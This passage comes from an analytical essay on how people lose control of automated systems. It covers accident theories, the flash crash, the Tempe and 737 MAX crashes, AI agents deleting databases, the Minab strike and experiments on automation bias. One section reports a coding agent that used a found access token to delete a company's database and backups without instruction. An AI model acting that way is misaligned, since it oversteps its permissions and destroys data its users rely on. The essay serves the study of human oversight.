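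The two sides therefore have different burdens of proof. Someone who wants the risk investigated needs only to show that it is not negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside needs to be almost certain that it is. Price compares the editorial with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, but its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit based on commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. With eight billion lives at stake, even a chance that small would mean 800 expected deaths. The comparison is very rough, though, because airlines repeat flights every day and nobody knows what would count as one flight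 for AI.

One objection is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but denies that it applies here, because respected experts in the field think the chance is far from tiny. Their estimates are enough to justify investigating the risk, though they could be wrong, and Price does not claim otherwise.

Price also objects that the editorial attacks people's motives, as when it suggests that talk of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating such questions about the politics of risk from the evaluation of particular risks. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. But Price's criticism does not apply to Nature's warning that the same talk could speed up an arms race in military AI and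 make a catastrophic war more likely. By Price's own rule, a danger of that size also deserves scrutiny, even if it is improbable.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to divide attention and resources between present harms and long-term risks. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns mainly about present harms, takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance. Under Price's rule, a regulator with ten inspectors should not ignore the risk of a takeover, but the rule doesn't specify how many of them to move from checking the software that courts use today.

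## Accidents in automated systems: what case reports show

Much of what regulators know about how people lose control of machines comes from accidents. Investigators of serious accidents can often reconstruct to the second what the machine did and what the people around it knew. Since the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, researchers have disagreed about whether better management could prevent such accidents.

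A relief valve in the cooling system opened, as it should have, and then stuck. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. In fact, it meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water was escaping, but another instrument appeared to show that there was too much of it, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built,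 though they may be very rare. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have weeks to correct a mistake, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators know what will happen if they open a gate.

Perrow thought no organisation could manage such a plant well. Staff would have to follow drilled orders instantly because the plant is tightly coupled, yet also work out for themselves what is going on because it is complex. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

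In the late 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and called them high-reliability organisations. On the carriers, young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck with few serious accidents. The Berkeley group put this down to constant training, overlapping checks and rewards for people who report their own mistakes. Carriers also combine drill with flexibility by shifting authority as conditions change. In quiet periods officers give the orders, but during landings whoever knows most decides, and the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

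The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the records to support the Berkeley group but found more support for Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarm system created the danger, as Perrow would have expected, but no weapon exploded, and the Berkeley group could cite the officer's intervention as support for their theory.

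Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's theory is that an accident will happen eventually, so decades without one don't disprove it. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that its standards had slipped. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests, since he regarded the loss of the Challenger as an ordinary failure of management.

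### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson thought both sides confused safety with reliability. A perfectly reliable component can still cause an accident by following its instructions in a situation where doing so is dangerous. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety means keeping a system within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Operators, managers, regulators and legislators each control the level below them through control loops, and an accident happens when those loops fail to keep the system within its limits. An investigator who uses STAMP therefore examines what the company and the regulator knew and could have done, as well as the pilot or the broken part.

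Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the model to AI using its companion method, STPA, which analysts use to find possible failures before they happen. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, and diagram who controls what. They then identify unsafe control actions and search the control loop for possible causes. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts about AI for each part of the loop: the controller's rules, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the actuators and the delays between them. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online chats. They stress that every AI in such a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

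The method does not address the chess robot that blocks access to its own plug, because Barrett and colleagues deliberately left an AI's goals out of their analysis. They also considered only a simple kind of control system already in operation, which excludes groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. A more general weakness is that an analyst can describe almost any accident as a failure of control somewhere, so STAMP is more useful for suggesting where to investigate than for proving what caused an accident.

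Barrett and colleagues also set aside systems that have no single controller, and a stock market is one of those.

### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their joint findings on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the findings at length in *The Flash Crash*.

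At 2:32 p.m., on a day of unusual volatility, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect shares it already owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Such a rule is sensible in a calm market, because a seller with only a small share of the trading should not move the price much.

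But volume also rises in a panic. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and at that pace it needs about 83 minutes to finish. If 50,000 trade, it sells 4,500 and needs only about 17 minutes. The program therefore sold faster as trading became more frantic, when a human trader would probably have slowed down.

This loop could not have kept growing by itself. When the program sells 900 contracts, it adds 900 to the volume, which leads to 81 extra sales in the next minute, then about 7, until the effect dies out. For the selling to keep growing, each contract sold has to lead to more than about 11 contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09). High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, could supply that extra trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms often bought and sold at the same price, so a contract could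 change hands many times before it reached anyone who wanted to keep it. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, the volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of that morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, told the Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. An automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and at one point shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for a cent.

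The mutual fund company could have set a minimum price before placing the order, and it had 13 minutes to cancel it afterward. No person could have done anything in the last half second. The loop failed at its sensor, which measured volume when the danger showed in the price. The market as a whole fits Perrow's description well, since programs that worked as intended combined to do something none of their owners wanted. But the five-second pause suggests that engineers can loosen a tightly coupled system without making it simpler.

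It is uncertain how much the pause contributed to the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found in *The Flash Crash* that as prices fell, reports of trades in a fund that follows the same index reached the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could now tell which prices were out of date, or for both reasons.

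The trigger is also in dispute. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement issued the day after the official findings, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit." HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* criticized the findings for blaming one slow trader for a weakness in the structure of fast markets. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. An early version of their work supplied part of the official account, so their work is not independent support for it. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in line across exchanges. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they found that the first shares to lose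 this link were also the first to crash.

In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders with no intention of letting them go through. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but the plea does not establish what his orders did to the market. Aldrich and colleagues studied the complete record of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, because orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. The crash is one of the most closely recorded accidents in history, but there is still no agreement on its cause. Aldrich and colleagues explain that the question may never be settled, because nobody can rerun the day without Sarao or without the mutual fund's order, and outsiders cannot inspect the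 trading programs that were active.

### The death in Tempe

The facts of the Tempe crash are much less disputed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had the car's own data and a video of its operator. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car approached at about 44 miles an hour. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away. Even with Uber's limits on automatic braking, the car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres.

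It did not brake because the software never worked out what she was or where she was going:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | By turns along the next lane and nowhere |
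| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its label for the woman crossing the road, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still, even though she was walking steadily. The sensors worked, but the controller had a bad model of what they detected.

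When the software finally predicted a collision, it neither braked nor warned the operator for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The system was designed to respond in that situation by sounding a warning and slowing gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking and collision warning, but Uber had switched them off.

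The operator was the last safeguard. Her job was to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. The video shows her looking down towards her phone for a long time. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Researchers have also measured this tendency in experiments.

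The NTSB's statement of probable cause first names the operator's failure to monitor the road. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. Later it lists Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

Perrow's theory does not explain this crash well. Anyone who asked how the car would treat a person crossing in the wrong place could have found the fault in the software, and it is easy to foresee that an operator will get tired or bored. The repairs were also fairly simple. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking record when the object's label changed and braked hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems on. This supports the Berkeley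 group's view that an organisation can prevent such accidents if it looks for its own mistakes, which Uber did only after a death.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to bring the nose down whenever a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

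The aircraft carried two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

They could have stopped it with two switches that cut power to the motor on the tail. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and reached Jakarta safely, with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so neither crew knew the system existed. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the crew that crashed had enough intrinsic variety, because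 the right response was available to them, but not enough effective variety, because nobody had told them when to use it.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The written procedure required more strength and calm than pilots could be expected to have in that situation.

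The outer loops had failed years earlier. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds. The NTSB, which assisted the Indonesian investigators, pointed out in 2019 that this assumption ignored the many other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know about the change.

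They did not know partly because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. This is an old practice with a sound reason, since the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but it also means that a regulator can lose track of a design without anyone breaking a rule. STAMP fits the 737 MAX better than Perrow's theory does, because very little about the accident was mysterious once investigators had the documents. The information that would have prevented it existed inside Boeing but never reached the pilots or officials who could have acted on it.

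### An AI agent deletes a database

Unlike today's AI agents, the software in these accidents could not write its own commands. On 26 February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the online systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses for data engineers. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud using Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. Claude had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put them together to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

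The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the files from the old computer. The agent unpacked them, which restored the old state file, and then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let it go ahead. The restored file listed the real course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform, including the database with two and a half years of homework, along with the automatic backups.

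Fortune (2026) attributed the disaster to an error in setting up the new computer, which meant the software could not distinguish the live system from disposable copies. That explains the duplicates but not the deletion. Terraform created the duplicates because a file was missing, and the destroy command became dangerous once the correct file was restored. Both the agent and Grigorev were relying on an understanding of the system that was a few minutes out of date.

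The agent displayed what it was about to do and did not resist anyone. Grigorev was watching and could have stopped it, as he had already done once that evening. The weak point was his understanding of what the command would delete. He had given up reading Terraform's plans before they ran, which might have corrected his mistake. Amazon's staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the data about 24 hours later, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. He called the incident his own fault. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, keeps backups that Terraform cannot delete, and tests every night that they work.

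A second deletion, on 24 April, happened too fast for anyone to watch. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. The title comes from the agent's "confession", which is poor evidence because a language model can produce a plausible apology whether or not it describes what led to the deletion.

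*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, is a more useful account. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a delete request. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the work required. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to software requests.

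Railway has an interest in showing that the problem is solved, and the same post promotes its own agent tools. But the fix makes sense under any of the theories. The delay loosens the coupling, so people have time to correct an action they did not foresee. It works for accidents of this kind, but would be less reliable against a system that had a reason to keep its action unnoticed until the 48 hours had passed.

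### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, reports that about 120 children were killed. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

The case has become the best known in arguments about AI in war, but the official findings are not public. Investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, the military headquarters in charge of the war. An official told Egypt Independent that the findings were delayed because failures going back years had to be examined. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called for their release in July. The Pentagon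 had still not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The account below therefore relies mostly on unnamed officials who talked to reporters.

American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines data from many sources, identifies high-priority targets and helps choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was built into it and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

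The error seems to have begun long before Maven was involved. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. The New York Times (2026) describes satellite images that show new entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command.

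Two later reports describe missed chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder reports that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note went unread and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting software contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If the sources are right, at least one of the computer systems involved gave a correct warning.

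Whether AI was to blame depends partly on what counts as AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that humans were at fault. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the unpublished review, that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. A partisan newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), mentioned only AI from this list. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

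These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have processed its data exactly as Palantir designed it to and still have led people to approve targets faster than anyone could check them. Semafor reports that the system condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. An outdated label on a building does less harm in an office that plans a few strikes a week, because somebody has time to compare photographs. Nobody outside the investigation can say how long anyone looked at this target or whether a slower process would have caught the error, so it is unclear how much the speed mattered. The press accounts are good evidence that the information was out of date, but much weaker evidence about the part AI played.

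### Accidents that did not happen

Investigators write reports about failures, so a collection of reports contains very few successes. The Lion Air crew who landed safely with a faulty sensor are in the official record only because the next crew crashed. Grigorev stopped his agent once that evening, but he probably would not have published a post about it if nothing had gone wrong afterwards. Without a count of such rescues, nobody can calculate from accident reports how often human supervision works. Nor can anyone compare a machine's record with a person's without also knowing how many miles the cars drove or how many commands the agents ran. Aviation partly addresses this with confidential schemes for reporting near misses. Pilots use them tens of thousands of times a year, but they cannot report near misses they never notice.

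Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended thought that ending had been more likely than did people given the same facts without the ending. An analyst's note about a school in Minab looks like an unmistakable warning now. To judge whether ignoring it was negligent, an investigator would need to know how many other notes and alerts were waiting that week, and how many of them turned out to matter. Aldrich and colleagues make a similar point about the flash crash, which any of millions of orders could have started without anyone being able to foresee it.

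Blame for an accident tends to fall on the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and most of its criticism in the Tempe report concerns Uber, but Arizona prosecutors charged only the operator. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The charge was not unreasonable, because she had looked away for far too long. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that seldom required intervention, and had switched off the equipment that might have compensated for her inattention.

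Companies also influence which person or part of a system a report names as the cause. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several outages of Amazon's shopping website in one week of March 2026, one lasting six hours. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An investigator could as easily have named the agent, the wiki or whoever was responsible for updating the wiki.

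## Experiments on people who supervise machines

The usual answer to the fear of losing control is to keep a person in charge, such as a driver behind the wheel of a self-driving car or an officer who approves each target. Accident reports leave out most of the cases where this works, but researchers can count both successes and failures in an experiment.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine is harder than it sounds. She pointed out that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the rare, difficult cases without the everyday practice that would have helped. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth.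 After years of watching a machine do the work, a skilled operator may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when something has gone wrong.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In plants run by hand, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. They can't solve this just by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

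Bainbridge's most serious irony is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The paper included few measurements, but researchers have since tested several parts of its argument.

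### Missed events and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, against other available evidence. The best-known test is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

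Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. These are the average numbers of correct responses (the figure of 6.0 follows from the others by subtraction):

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where it was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless the events where it failed mattered more than 1.8 times as much as ordinary ones. They could easily matter more than that in a real cockpit, but real aids also fail less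 often. If the aid had failed at only 2 events in 100, and the students had handled the same share of those failures, each failure would have had to matter about 12 times as much as an ordinary event to outweigh the aid's benefit.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. In a later study, Skitka described a cockpit emergency to students and told them exactly how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They went with the more reliable source. This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly stopped looking at the gauges, rather than looking and choosing to believe the computer.

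Professionals can also trust machines too much. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

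### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars have a different problem, because they may have to start driving again within seconds. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich put 32 people in a simulator, where the car signaled them to take over 5 or 7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. Drivers given less time reacted faster, but they generally drove worse and checked less of the traffic around them. A fast response is therefore a poor measure of control, because a driver can take the wheel quickly without knowing what is in the next lane.

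In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied handovers with no emergency, in which 26 drivers could take over at their own pace. The drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Two years later Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster if the warning made a sound or if they had already done one takeover in the same experiment.

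At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. A carmaker has to allow for slow drivers, so the average response time is of limited use. Most of these studies measured how people respond to a request to take over, but the car in the Tempe crash gave its operator no useful warning, so she had to notice the danger herself.

### Better than a person, worse than the machine

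*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the idea that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average. They did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone.

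The result depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
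| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the human and the machine made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always knew which to believe would get 88% right. The people in the experiment got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, human supervision will help least with the systems that most outperform their supervisors, roughly as Bainbridge feared.

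In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the review to cover generative AI, which writes text or produces images. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The pattern was the same: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because few experiments tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

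These averages show that letting a person overrule a machine does not automatically make the system safer while keeping the machine's accuracy. Supervisors may still be useful, because the averages measure typical performance, and a company may keep a supervisor to prevent one terrible decision even if many others become slightly worse.

In other recent experiments, researchers planted errors to see whether people would catch them. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they could choose to consult. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. In another experiment that year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to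 pick job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. When it strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

### Losing the practice

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is difficult to test in a short experiment, so the evidence comes mostly from workplaces. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, and its quality depends on finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began to use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations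 in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study does not establish that doctors lost their skills to AI. They had been in medicine for 27 years on average, and it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to find an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. The number of examinations also nearly doubled, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been in more of a hurry, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if something besides the AI had changed.

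Other studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years. Detection without AI held steady, and doctors who were already good at it stayed good. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions another trial that found neither gain nor loss.

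There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In a randomised experiment from 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Bainbridge had foreseen this too, warning that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills it learned by doing the job, and that the next generation won't have them.

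### Twice the output

If human checking matters, less of it should lead to more mistakes. A software company came close to testing this unintentionally when its technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of these developers. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. The average rose from 21 a month to 44 by April 2026. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use increased output by about 50%, and they could not determine how much of the remaining rise was also due to AI.

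The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. Some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading. In other cases, the reviewer may have been like the soldier who presses "confirm" without knowing why, which would not count as meaningful human control under any account of it. Automated reviewers filled the gap, with their coverage rising from 19% to 84%.

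Yet the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. These results count against the simple view that quality collapses when oversight weakens. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught few problems, or the automated reviewers may have caught as many.

But the reversal rate is a narrow measure of quality, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues had no data on defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, and these problems can take years to appear. Because output grew so much, a stable reversal rate also means more reversals in total. The firm had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may get worse results.

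The study does show that human review was the part of the control loop that came under strain. The AI only had to write more than its reviewers had time to read, and its work did not have to be too clever for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that in AI laboratories, too, the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before the output goes beyond what experts can understand.

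### Laws that require a human

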